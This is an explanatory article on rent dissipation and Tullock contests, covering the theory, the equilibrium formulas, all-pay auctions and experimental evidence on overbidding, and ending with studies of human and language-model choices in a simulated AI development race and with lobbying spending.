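# Rent dissipation and Tullock contests: how races for a prize waste its value

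## What a race for a prize wastes, and how to count it

Rent dissipation occurs when people competing for a prize use up its value by spending to win it. When several companies lobby for one licence, each pays its lobbyists whether or not it wins, and together they may spend much of what the licence is worth. A Tullock contest is a mathematical model of this kind of competition, in which spending more improves a contestant's chance of winning. The American economist Gordon Tullock described the loss in 1967 and published the model in 1980. Economists have since applied these ideas to lobbying, lawsuits and patent races, and the same reasoning applies to companies and states racing to develop artificial intelligence.

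### The missing cost of monopoly

Tullock began with a puzzle about monopoly. A monopolist charges more than a competitive industry would, so some customers stop buying even though they would have paid more than the product costs to make. Economists call their loss, which nobody gains, the deadweight loss. Other customers keep buying at the higher price, and the extra money they spend becomes the monopolist's profit. Economists of the 1950s treated that profit as a transfer that left the country as rich as before, because the owner gained every dollar the customers lost. They therefore measured only the deadweight loss, and their estimates were very small. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reproduces two for the United States: Arnold Harberger's 0.07 percent of national output for 1929 and David Schwartzman's 0.01 percent for 1954.

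Such figures embarrassed economists, who had denounced monopoly for decades. Tullock's 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, opens with the economist Robert Mundell's warning that someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important" unless theorists re-examined their tools. In 1966, Harvey Leibenstein had suggested that the real damage lies in inefficient production, because firms sheltered from competition grow slack and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted this, since an owner who keeps the profits has reason to pursue them even without competitors.

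He looked for the missing cost in the profit itself. In the example he later used, a firm in a competitive industry earns close to nothing. It would earn $100 if its rivals left, and it can force them out by spending $99. If the outcome is certain, the firm spends the money and ends up $1 ahead. Properly kept books show only that $1, so an economist who looks for monopoly in profit figures will find hardly any, even though customers still pay the full $100. If the $99 bought lobbyists' hours that produced nothing else, the economy has lost $99 worth of work, a loss that counts as zero under the transfer theory.

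Richard Posner, a law professor, used this to criticize the published estimates in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974). Harberger and Schwartzman had inferred monopoly pricing from above-average rates of return, but Posner pointed out that a firm that has paid for its monopoly should earn only a normal return.

Theft shows how a transfer can waste resources. A thief who takes $100 gains what the victim loses, so the transfer itself leaves total income unchanged. But Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, note that would-be thieves use up time and equipment before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so total income has already fallen when the money changes hands. Potential victims add to the loss when they buy protection. Posner also uses theft to distinguish the two losses from monopoly. If a thief carries three radios out of a house and drops and breaks one, the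 broken radio corresponds to the deadweight loss, while the effort put into stealing and guarding against theft corresponds to the cost that Tullock added.

The argument had a poor reception. By Tullock's account, the *American Economic Review* rejected the paper as wrong, and its referee advised him to drop the part about theft. George Stigler turned it down for the *Journal of Political Economy* because the ideas were already well known. The *Southern Economic Journal* also rejected it as wrong. The new and obscure *Western Economic Journal* accepted it and put "Theft" in the title, but Tullock recalled no response to it. In 1974 the *American Economic Review* published essentially the same theory in Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which analysed competition for import licences and gave rent-seeking its name. Krueger did not cite Tullock's article, and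 he assumed she had not seen it.

Tullock later raised a difficulty for his own theory. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) recounts that from 1972 onwards he noticed that people seemed to spend far less on seeking political favours than the favours were worth, at least in the United States. He suggested that politicians who answer to voters must hide their favours in roundabout forms, which leaves less to compete for, and that members of an interest group tend to leave the lobbying to one another. Gary Becker, who also modelled interest groups competing for transfers, left their spending out of the social cost and concluded that political redistribution is efficient. Much of that disagreement is about what to count as a social cost.

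### The terms

A rent is a gain above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* describes it as what producers receive minus the lowest sum they would have accepted. Monopoly profit is the standard example. Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture a rent instead of creating new value. A contest is a competition in which competitors can't recover the effort they put in, win or lose, unlike an ordinary auction, where losing bidders keep their money.

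The dissipation rate is the contestants' total spending divided by the value of the prize. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 prize. Theory predicts that they will spend $50 in total in equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing only its own spending, but they actually spend $80. The extra $30 is overbidding. The dissipation rate is 80 percent, so a fifth of the prize's value remains even though the firms spent 60 percent more than predicted. Overdissipation would begin only if their total spending exceeded $100. Hillman and Long add that contestants in equilibrium do not spend more than the prize is worth, so an explanation of overdissipation has to include emotion or some other departure from rational choice.

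### From spending to waste

The dissipation rate measures what contestants spend, which may be well above or well below what society loses. Estimating the waste requires knowing where the money went.

Some of the spending in a contest pays for labour and materials that the contest uses up. Society loses whatever they would have produced elsewhere, as Tollison (2012) explains in *The economic theory of rent seeking*. The count includes the effort of the winner, the losers and anyone defending a rent they already hold, since an incumbent's lawyers are kept from other work just as a challenger's are. Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, offers a useful checklist: the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, the goods destroyed in the theft, and the deadweight loss.

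Some payments only move money from one person to another, so Tollison excludes bribes from the cost of rent-seeking. If a lobbyist takes a regulator to dinner, Tollison subtracts the dinner's value to the regulator from that cost. A supplier's profit is also a transfer. For example, a lawyer with a rare talent for regulatory hearings may charge far more than she could earn in any other work, and the excess is her profit.

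A bribe is a transfer, but Krueger warns that the competition to receive it uses up years of work. Bribes raise the income that people expect from a government post, so more of them take degrees to qualify for one, and some accept unemployment while they wait for an appointment.

Contestants may also create something useful while competing. When regulators fixed American air fares, airlines competed through lavish service, which passengers enjoyed. We subtract such benefits from the total waste, valuing them at what they are worth to the people who receive them rather than what they cost to provide. Finally, we add any harm the race does to outsiders, since contestants' spending doesn't include it.

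In an invented example, two ferry companies compete for the sole right to run a route, which is worth $10 million to the winner. Together they pay $4 million to lawyers, who could have earned $3 million elsewhere, and $2 million in bribes to an official. Each company also spends $1.5 million surveying the harbour channel to strengthen its bid. The published survey charts are worth $2 million to other boats, but the survey vessels tear $1 million worth of fishing nets.

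| Item ($ million) | Paid | Resources used up | Transfer | Value created | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bribes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two surveys | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The dissipation rate is 90 percent. The contest uses up $6 million of resources and does $1 million of damage to nets, but it also produces useful charts worth $2 million, so the waste is $5 million, or half the prize. If rival candidates for the official's job had earlier used up $1 million worth of effort in the hope of such bribes, the waste would be $6 million. The count excludes the deadweight loss from monopoly fares, because passengers would bear it even if the government had handed out the route without a contest.

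### When effort enlarges the prize

Contestants can put too much effort into a race even when that effort produces something valuable. Tollison comes close to denying this when he concludes that private competition does not generally involve rent-seeking costs: children who dream of professional basketball get health and fun from the practice, and siblings competing for an inheritance look after their parents. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, examined contests in which everyone's effort makes the prize bigger, though each further dollar adds less than the one before. The group does best when one more dollar of effort would add exactly one dollar to the prize. Chung proved that if each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, the contestants together always spend more than that.

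When total spending is at its best level, each contestant can still gain by spending more, even though the group loses. In Chung's worked example, the prize equals twice the square root of total effort, with both measured here in millions of dollars. The best total is $1 million, which yields a prize of $2 million and a surplus, the prize minus total effort, of $1 million. If two firms spend $500,000 each, each expects to come out $500,000 ahead. If one then adds $100,000, the prize grows by slightly less than that, so the pair is a little worse off. But that firm's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent, and its expected gain rises by about $44,000, while its rival's falls by about $47,000. The rival has the same incentive to spend more, and they settle at a total of $2.25 million, for a prize of $3 million and a surplus of $750,000, which is 25 percent below the best possible.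 With ten firms, the loss reaches 81 percent.

In the two-firm case, the ordinary dissipation rate would be 75 percent. That greatly overstates the damage, because much of the spending increased the prize. Chung proposes measuring the share of the attainable surplus that the contest destroys, which is 25 percent in this case.

The result depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly extra spending improves a contestant's odds. If spending hardly changes the odds, contestants gain little by outspending rivals, and each prefers to let the others enlarge the prize. Total effort then falls short of the best level. Chung also counts only the value that goes to the winner. A vaccine or a scientific method may be worth far more to the public than to the firm that sells it, in which case effort that seems excessive when only the contestants are counted may be too little for society.

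Society can also lose value when nobody enters the race. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, studied contestants who must commit a minimum stake to enter. When the competitors are strong, each sometimes stays out, and occasionally all of them do. Society then loses nothing if the prize was only a privilege to be handed to somebody, but if it was a discovery, the discovery goes unmade, a loss they call the "lost treasure".

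### The value of being first

In many races the prize goes to whoever finishes first, and its size may have little to do with what society gains from the winner's speed. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) gives an extreme example. Everyone in a community owns claims to 200 units of corn if the season turns out well and 80 if it turns out badly. One person secretly learns that it will be good. She sells her bad-season claims, which she knows to be worthless, buys good-season claims at the old price, and ends up with 333 units. The harvest is no larger, so her extra 133 units come from her neighbours, and the community as a whole gains nothing from her knowledge. Had everyone learned the news together, prices would have shifted and each person would have kept 200 units. When people can still change what they plant, public knowledge of the season does have social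 value, but Hirshleifer found that the private reward for knowing it first is still excessive.

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge, which time would have revealed anyway, from discovery, which somebody has to make. An invention is a discovery, but when a rival is close behind, the winner only makes it available sooner. Stiglitz (2008), in *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights*, treats this as the basic fault of patents, because society gains from having the invention earlier while the first finisher collects its entire value. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million a year, a patent lets the winner collect that sum for ten years, and the runner-up would have finished six months later. Ignoring interest, the prize is $100 million and the winner's lead is worth $5 million to society. If the racers spend an extra $40 million to gain those six months, that spending dissipates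 only 40 percent of the prize but is eight times what the six months are worth to society.

The waste can rarely be calculated so exactly in real cases because, as Stiglitz concedes, we generally can't know when somebody else would have made the discovery. He regards the human genome as an exception. By the early 1990s an international project was on course to decode it, and private companies spent heavily to finish a day, a month or at most a year sooner, since whoever identified a gene first could patent it. Stiglitz sees very little social benefit in finishing that much sooner. He may be too harsh, because a test for breast cancer risk that arrives a year early can save lives, but the company that held the patent on such a test could charge several thousand dollars for it long after that year was over.

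## Calculating how much contestants will spend

Tullock's 1980 model predicts total spending from the number of contestants, what the prize is worth to each, and how strongly spending affects the odds. Its basic case is the lottery contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, as in a raffle where every dollar buys one ticket.

### The lottery contest

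Suppose n contestants compete for a prize worth V to each of them. They choose their spending at the same time and care only about their average gain. If one contestant spends x and everybody together spends X, its chance of winning is x/X and its average gain is

V·x/X − x

Another dollar buys this contestant one more ticket but also dilutes the tickets it already holds. By calculus, the dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The contestant keeps spending while that extra chance is worth more than a dollar, and stops when

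V(X − x)/X² = 1

Identical contestants spend the same amount in equilibrium, so X = nx. Substituting this gives

V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore x = (n − 1)V/n²

The n contestants together spend (n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation rate is (n − 1)/n. That is 50 percent for two contestants, 67 percent for three and 90 percent for ten.

Two firms competing for $100 therefore spend $25 each. One more dollar would raise a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth the dollar it costs. If each spent only $10, another dollar would add about 2.4 points, so both would want to spend more. With ten firms, each spends only $9, but total spending rises from $50 to $90, and each firm's expected gain falls from $25 to $1.

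Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that as a rival spends more, a firm's best response first rises and then falls. For a $100 prize, the best response is $16 against a rival who spends $4, $25 against one who spends $25, and $16 again against one who spends $64. A contestant who is seen to spend heavily can therefore make others cut back.

### Patent races as lotteries

Some patent races fit this formula exactly. In a standard model from around 1980, each firm makes a single upfront investment, which sets its chance of making the discovery on any given day. The first firm to succeed gets the patent, and the others get nothing. Hinnosaar (2018) explains in *Optimal sequential contests* that this race is equivalent to a lottery contest if doubling the investment doubles the daily chance and firms value a patent in ten years as much as one tomorrow. A firm with 30 percent of the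 total investment then has a 30 percent chance of finishing first. Hinnosaar credits Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe with the first proof, in 2003.

The daily chance of success in this model never changes, so a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to succeeding than it was on its first day. The model may describe screening chemicals for a drug, but it poorly describes a project that advances step by step.

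### Decisiveness

In Tullock's general formula, a contestant's chance of winning is its spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of everyone's spending raised to the same power. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, which depends on how reliably the bigger spender wins. If one of two contestants spends twice as much as the other, its odds of winning are 2 to 1 when r is 1, 8 to 1 when r is 3, and about 1.4 to 1 when r is 0.5. In a contest for grants, r is low if the committee can barely tell good proposals from bad ones. In a patent race, r is below 1 if doubling the investment less than doubles the daily chance of discovery.

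The same derivation now gives spending of r(n − 1)V/n² per contestant and a dissipation rate of r(n − 1)/n. This is an equilibrium only if contestants at least break even. Since each wins V/n on average, r can be no higher than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. At that limit, the contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) combines earlier proofs to show that average total spending stays at V for any higher r, provided all contestants follow the same strategy.

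| Contestants | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that Tullock's formula follows from a short list of conditions, such as that spending more always helps and that counting in cents instead of dollars changes nothing. Corchón disputes one of them, that when a contestant withdraws, the others' odds relative to each other stay the same. In his example of a three-team football league, Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their own matches, but Team 2 earns many points against Team 3, which sometimes beats Team 1. Team 1 wins the league half the time, but would always win if Team 3 withdrew. The formula is therefore less reliable when contestants win by beating particular rivals.

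### Can contestants spend more than the prize?

Tullock also applied the formula beyond its limit. With two contestants and r = 3, it gives a dissipation rate of 150 percent, so each would spend $75 on a $100 prize. But a 50 percent chance of winning $100 is worth only $50, so each would expect to lose $25 and would do better to spend nothing.

The calculus gives the wrong answer because it compares $75 only with amounts close to it. If the rival spends $75, $74 and $76 are both slightly worse than $75, but zero is better than all three. It isn't stable for one contestant to drop out either, because the other would then cut its spending to almost nothing, which would tempt the first to come back. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each contestant picks its spending at random according to fixed probabilities.

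Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that expected spending never exceeds the prize in any equilibrium, mixed or not. The proof has two steps:

1. A contestant can always spend nothing, which costs nothing. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody expects to lose money.
2. Somebody always wins the prize, so the contestants' expected gains add up to V minus their expected total spending. Since none of those gains is negative, expected total spending cannot be more than V.

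Neither step uses Tullock's formula, so the result also holds for other rules for picking the winner. Contestants can still spend more than the prize in a single play. In one of Baye and colleagues' examples, two contestants bid whole dollars for a $3 prize with r = 3. In equilibrium, each bids nothing with probability 1/7, $1 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 3/7. Their total averages $2.57, or 86 percent of the prize, but in 9 plays out of 49 both bid $2 and together spend $4.

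As bidding steps get finer, the contestants' average total spending gets closer to the full value of the prize. In a 1989 experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, the prize was worth 80 steps, which gives predicted spending of between 97.5 and 100 percent of the prize. Millner and Pratt had instead tested a prediction of 150 percent.

The proof measures the prize by what it is worth to the contestants, but an outsider usually knows only its money value. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) show in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* that if two contestants in a lottery contest each value the prize at more than twice its money value, perhaps because they enjoy winning, together they will spend more than that money value. They also consider contestants who care less about each further dollar of prize money. Such contestants can overspend on small prizes and underspend on large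 ones, which would help explain Tullock's observation that people spend little on seeking very valuable political favours.

### When the biggest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid. No set of fixed bids can be an equilibrium, because a bidder tied for first would gain by adding a dollar, and one well ahead would gain by bidding less.

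Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, worked out what equal bidders do instead. With two bidders, each picks a bid at random between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. If the prize is $100, a bid of $30 against a rival who bids this way wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in $30 on average and costs $30. Every other bid up to $100 also breaks even. This is an equilibrium because neither bidder can do better by changing strategy.

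Each contestant bids $50 on average, so the expected total is $100. The total exceeds $100 in half of all plays and can approach $200.

Adding bidders does not change the expected total, because each bids less on average. With ten equal bidders, half of all bids are below 0.2 percent of the prize, while a few are very large. Because the expected total stays the same, Hillman and Samet had reason to expect full dissipation even among a handful of competitors. Risk-averse bidders spend less, which weakens this conclusion.

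A minimum stake also lowers spending. If two bidders must commit at least $20 to compete for $100, each stays out a fifth of the time, so nobody enters in 4 percent of plays and total spending averages $96. As the number of potential bidders grows, the average falls towards $80.

### Unequal contestants

Spending also falls when one contestant has more to gain than another. Suppose the prize in an all-pay auction is worth $100 to one bidder and $60 to the other. The weaker bidder will never bid more than $60, so the stronger one can gain almost $40 by bidding just above that. In equilibrium, the stronger bidder picks any amount between $0 and $60 with equal likelihood, for an average of $30. The weaker bidder stays out 40 percent of the time and otherwise bids in the same way, for an overall average of $18.

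Neither bidder can do better by changing its strategy. If the weaker bidder bids $30, it wins half the time, which is worth $30 to it, so it breaks even. If the stronger bidder bids $30, it wins whenever its rival stays out or bids less, which happens 70 percent of the time. That is worth $70 to it on average, so it nets $40, the same amount it could have guaranteed itself. Expected total spending is $48. Two bidders who each valued the prize at $60 would be expected to spend $60 in total, so raising one bidder's valuation to $100 reduces spending.

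In a lottery contest with the same valuations, Corchón's formula gives spending of about $23 and $14, or $37.50 in all. The formula also implies that a contestant takes part only if it values the prize at more than the others would spend in total without it. A third contestant who values the prize at $30 would stay out, because its first dollar would raise its expected winnings by less than a dollar. The n in the formulas should therefore count only contestants who would take part.

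Higher costs reduce a firm's chance of winning in the same way as a lower valuation of the prize. A firm that must spend twice as much to produce the same effort has the same chance of winning as a firm with ordinary costs that values the prize half as much.

The rules may also favour one side. If two otherwise equal contestants compete for $100 and one would have a 90 percent chance of winning at equal spending, each spends just $9, so the favourite still wins 90 percent of the time. To judge asymmetry in a real race, we need to know what each side would gain, what its effort costs, and whether the prize-giver is impartial.

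### Free entry

Posner concluded that rents are fully dissipated without specifying how the winner is determined. He assumed that obtaining a monopoly is a competitive activity with constant costs, so firms keep entering and spending until the expected profit is zero. Under these assumptions, the resources used up are worth as much as the monopoly.

The lottery formula agrees with Posner's conclusion only when the number of contestants is very large, but people won't keep entering if they can earn more elsewhere. Corchón calculates how many will enter. If the prize is $100 and each potential contestant could earn $1 in productive work instead, ten enter, spend $90 between them and give up $10 in earnings. If productive work pays $4, five enter, spend $80 and give up $20. The full cost is $100 in both cases, so Posner's conclusion holds if we count what the contestants could have earned.

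Contestants need not use up the whole prize if outsiders can't enter. As Hillman and Samet note, only a few people may have the special knowledge or official connections needed to compete. A lottery contest between two such insiders uses up half the prize, however many others would like to join.

### Contestants who move in turn

The calculations so far assume that contestants choose their spending without seeing what the others spend. Hinnosaar studied contestants who commit their spending one after another, each seeing the total already committed. In a lottery contest between two equals, each spends the same as if they had chosen simultaneously. With three, the first mover spends more to discourage the others. They cut back, but by less than the first mover added, so total spending rises.

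For a $100 prize, the three spend about $36, $26 and $17, or $79 in all, compared with $67 when they choose at the same time. Earlier movers do better than later ones, but even the first expects to gain only $9.60, less than the $11.10 each would expect if all three moved at once.

When contestants move one after another, the dissipation rate reaches 91 percent with four contestants and 96 percent with five. It would take 24 contestants choosing simultaneously to reach 96 percent. Each additional sequential mover roughly halves what is left of the prize, so five to ten are enough for nearly full dissipation.

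These results hold only if later movers can see how much earlier movers have committed to spend, and earlier movers cannot back out. If spending is secret, the contestants are in effect choosing simultaneously, even if they start years apart. Hinnosaar therefore recommends secrecy when the effort is wasteful, as in lobbying, and disclosure when more effort is desirable, as in some research.

### Races with several stages

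Many races consist of a series of smaller contests, and an early lead can discourage the side that is behind. In a best-of-three contest for $100 between equals, where each battle is a lottery contest, each side expects to gain $25 from the last battle if the score reaches one win each. The winner of the first battle therefore has $75 at stake in the second, because winning brings $100 and losing leaves an expected $25. The other side has only $25 at stake, because losing leaves it with nothing. The leader spends about $14 on the second battle, its rival spends less than $5, and the leader wins three times out of four. Combined spending over the whole contest averages $64, which is more than the $50 for a single battle but well below the $100 prize.

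Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that two contestants never fully dissipate the prize in such a series if it can end after a finite number of battles. The theorem covers battles with a decisiveness of at most 1, so it does not apply to a series of all-pay auctions.

Making the series longer does not necessarily bring spending close to the full prize. In a tug-of-war, where a contestant must get a certain number of wins ahead, the dissipation rate stays below a fixed limit of less than 100 percent, however large the required lead. Early wins keep their value, and a contestant who falls far behind spends almost nothing.

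Spending can come arbitrarily close to the full prize if leads are easy to lose. Deng and colleagues show this for contests in which the winner needs a long run of consecutive victories, where a single defeat wipes out the leader's progress. They find the same when outside shocks repeatedly give the challenger another chance to overtake the leader. For example, Nokia dominated the market for simple mobile phones, but smartphones changed what a phone maker had to be good at. To predict spending in a long race, we therefore need to know how much of a lead will survive the next shock.

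## Checking the calculation against experiments and real contests

Outsiders can rarely see how much effort a real contestant puts in, so economists have tested these formulas mostly in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, students receive some money, choose how much of it to spend trying to win a prize, and keep the rest.

Millner and Pratt ran the first experimental test of Tullock's model in 1989, with pairs of students competing for $8. In the lottery contest (r = 1), theory predicts that each student will spend $2. They averaged $2.24, so each pair used up 56 percent of the prize instead of 50. With r = 3, pairs used up 84 percent, about 15 percent below the correct prediction, which Baye and colleagues derived five years later. Their spending had first looked very cautious because it was compared with a mistaken prediction of 150 percent.

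Later experimenters found much more overbidding in lottery contests. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests between equals. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than predicted. The median overbidding rate was 72 percent, and the rates in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent.

Whether overbidding of 72 percent uses up the whole prize depends on the number of players. In theory, two players together spend 50 percent of the prize's value, so spending 72 percent more than predicted raises their total to 86 percent. Four players spend 75 percent in theory, and the same overbidding raises their total to 129 percent. In general, n players spend more than the prize is worth if they overbid by more than 1/(n − 1), which is 100 percent for two players, 33 percent for four and 11 percent for ten.

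Overbidding also tends to grow with the number of players. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) gave each student 1,200 tokens per round to compete for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. The students played ten rounds in groups of two, four or nine, with new opponents each round.

| Players | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Overbidding | Total spending as share of prize |
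|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 32% | 66% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 60% | 120% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 230% | 293% |

In theory, people should spend less when they face more rivals, but these students each spent about the same in every group size. Groups of nine therefore spent more than $29 in total, on average, to win $10. Against rivals who spent this much, a student would have done best to spend nothing.

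### Why people overbid

One explanation is that people make mistakes, and that the experiment leaves more room to bid above the prediction than below it. Someone who picks bids at random between 0 and 1,200 will average 600, however many rivals there are. The predicted bid falls from 250 to 99 as the group grows from two to nine, so the same random bidding produces more overbidding in the larger group.

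Sheremeta tested this by changing how much money people could spend. Groups of four competed for a prize of 120, for which the predicted spending is 22.5 each. Players who received 60 spent 29.3 on average, while players who received 40 spent 21.0. The theory predicts no difference between them, since both could afford 22.5. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20, close to what the players spent. However, players who received 60 were also richer, and may have spent more for that reason.

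Mistakes in a lottery contest also cost little and are hard to notice. Suppose four people compete for $100 and three of them spend the predicted $18.75 each. On average, the fourth gains $6.25 by spending the same amount and $2.50 by spending twice as much. The difference of $3.75 is easy to miss when each round ends with either $100 or nothing.

Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017) examined the same 30 studies in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment on Sheremeta's review of the same title. They found that overbidding first rises with players' starting money and then falls. They estimate that it peaks when the starting money is roughly one and a half times the value of the prize. They suggest that people with a great deal of money care less about winning additional money, which would eventually outweigh the extra room for mistakes that comes with having more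 to bid.

Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked players to compete once more for a prize of zero. He told them they would pay their bids and receive no money if they won, yet more than 40 percent still bid. Those who bid more for nothing had also tended to bid more for the real prize, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Some of the players who bid for nothing may have been confused, or have felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

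If winning is worth an extra $20 to everyone competing for $100, they should behave as if the prize were $120, which raises spending by 20 percent in a group of any size. The pleasure of winning alone therefore cannot explain Lim and colleagues' results, because it would have to be worth about a third of the prize in a group of two and more than twice the prize in a group of nine.

People may also care about finishing ahead of others, which would make a rival's loss a reason to bid. Attitudes to risk do not help explain overbidding, because people who dislike risk generally spend less in these experiments. The common tendency to exaggerate small chances and underrate large ones does not explain it either, because it should roughly halve spending when there are two players, but pairs overbid too.

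### What experience changes

Most experiments last 30 rounds or fewer, so the players may just need more practice. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) had fixed groups of three play 60 rounds for a prize of 1,000 points. Theory predicts total spending of 667 points.

Practice helped only when players could see what their rivals had done. Groups that learned everyone's spending and earnings after each round spent an average of 752 points in the last 30 rounds, 13 percent above the prediction. Groups in which players learned only their own results spent an average of 1,110, which was 67 percent above the prediction and more than the prize. In those rounds, 70 percent of these players earned less than if they had never bid.

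The researchers then let players choose whether to make each purchase public or private. Players kept the vast majority of their spending private, and their groups averaged about 1,200 points in the last 30 rounds. Publishing past spending could therefore reduce waste, but contestants may not volunteer the information. This is consistent with Hinnosaar's case for secrecy, which concerns rivals who see a commitment before they choose their own spending, whereas Fallucchi and colleagues' players saw the figures only after the round.

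In another version, the players divided the prize in proportion to their spending instead of drawing a winner. This removes luck but leaves the equilibrium unchanged. When players saw only their own earnings, total spending fell to 657 points, almost exactly the predicted amount. Clearer feedback probably helped, although this version also took away the pleasure of being the only winner. Showing players their rivals' results raised total spending in this version to 794 points, because they copied whoever had earned the most. Under this rule, the biggest spender always earns the most when total spending is below the prize.

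Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, used the same 30 studies and found that people overbid more when they play only once. The evidence for this is thin. Only 7 of the 39 data points come from single-round contests, all from the United States. The difference became clear only after Chowdhury and Marini added a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, which took just five values.

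Experience did not eliminate overbidding in all-pay auctions either. In *Highly Competitive Contests*, Rentschler and Turocy (2015) had pairs in Guatemala bid 40 times for a prize worth either 15 or 30. Each bidder received a private and sometimes misleading signal of the value. When the prize was worth the same to both bidders, its average value was 22.5, and theory predicted combined bids of 21.9 to 22.5, depending on the accuracy of the signals. In the last 20 rounds, combined bids averaged 28.8 with poor signals and 30.7 with good ones, about 128 and 137 percent of the average prize. These gaps were not statistically significant, because each condition had only 12 pairs and the pairs differed widely. The gaps were significant when the prize could be worth different amounts to the two bidders. Many people bid either very little or very aggressively, so the average describes few of them.

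### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race in which people take risks instead of spending money. In every round, two players each choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

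The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner may then lose all their points to a setback. A winner who always played Unsafe faces the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, and one who played Unsafe half the time faces half that risk. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the points from each round.

Unlike in a Tullock contest, the players spend nothing on effort, so the race has no dissipation rate, and the leader wins for certain, as in an all-pay auction. But the race can destroy most of what the players could have earned. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60 percent, each expects only 27. However, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the race with a single Unsafe move, which raises that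 player's expected score to about 103.

People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so and when they had fallen behind. The researchers found these two patterns in an exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed, and they did not assign anyone to fall behind, so the patterns need to be tested again.

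In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models through the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

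These percentages may not measure the models' attitudes to risk. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. It played Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story that accompanied the same rules.

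The race also gives no direct evidence about how much language models would spend to win a prize. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) looked for published comparisons of people and language models in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none. Teo expects models to stay close to the equilibrium in well-known games because their training data contain the solutions, but nobody has tested that prediction in these contests.

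### Lobbying: less spending than expected

Overbidding in the laboratory makes it harder to explain why lobbying spending seems so small compared with the favours at stake. American companies and interest groups report spending a few billion dollars a year on federal lobbying. The federal government spends several trillion, and it also sets tariffs, tax breaks and regulations that can be worth a great deal to particular firms. If only one percent of its budget consisted of favours that groups could compete for, the prize would be tens of billions of dollars a year.

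Free-riding within interest groups, which Tullock suggested, can explain why they spend much less than the calculation predicts. Suppose two industries of ten firms each compete in a lottery contest for a tariff worth $100 million, which the firms in the winning industry share equally. Each firm stands to gain only $10 million, so it spends as if that were the whole prize. The two industries together spend $5 million, whereas two single firms competing for the full $100 million would together spend $50 million.

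Experiments give this explanation only limited support. Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reports that groups overbid even more than individuals do, and that larger groups usually beat smaller ones even where theory predicts the opposite. People seem to work harder for their own side than the free-riding argument predicts. But members of a laboratory group face a common opponent, and a firm deciding whether to pay its trade association may not feel the same loyalty.

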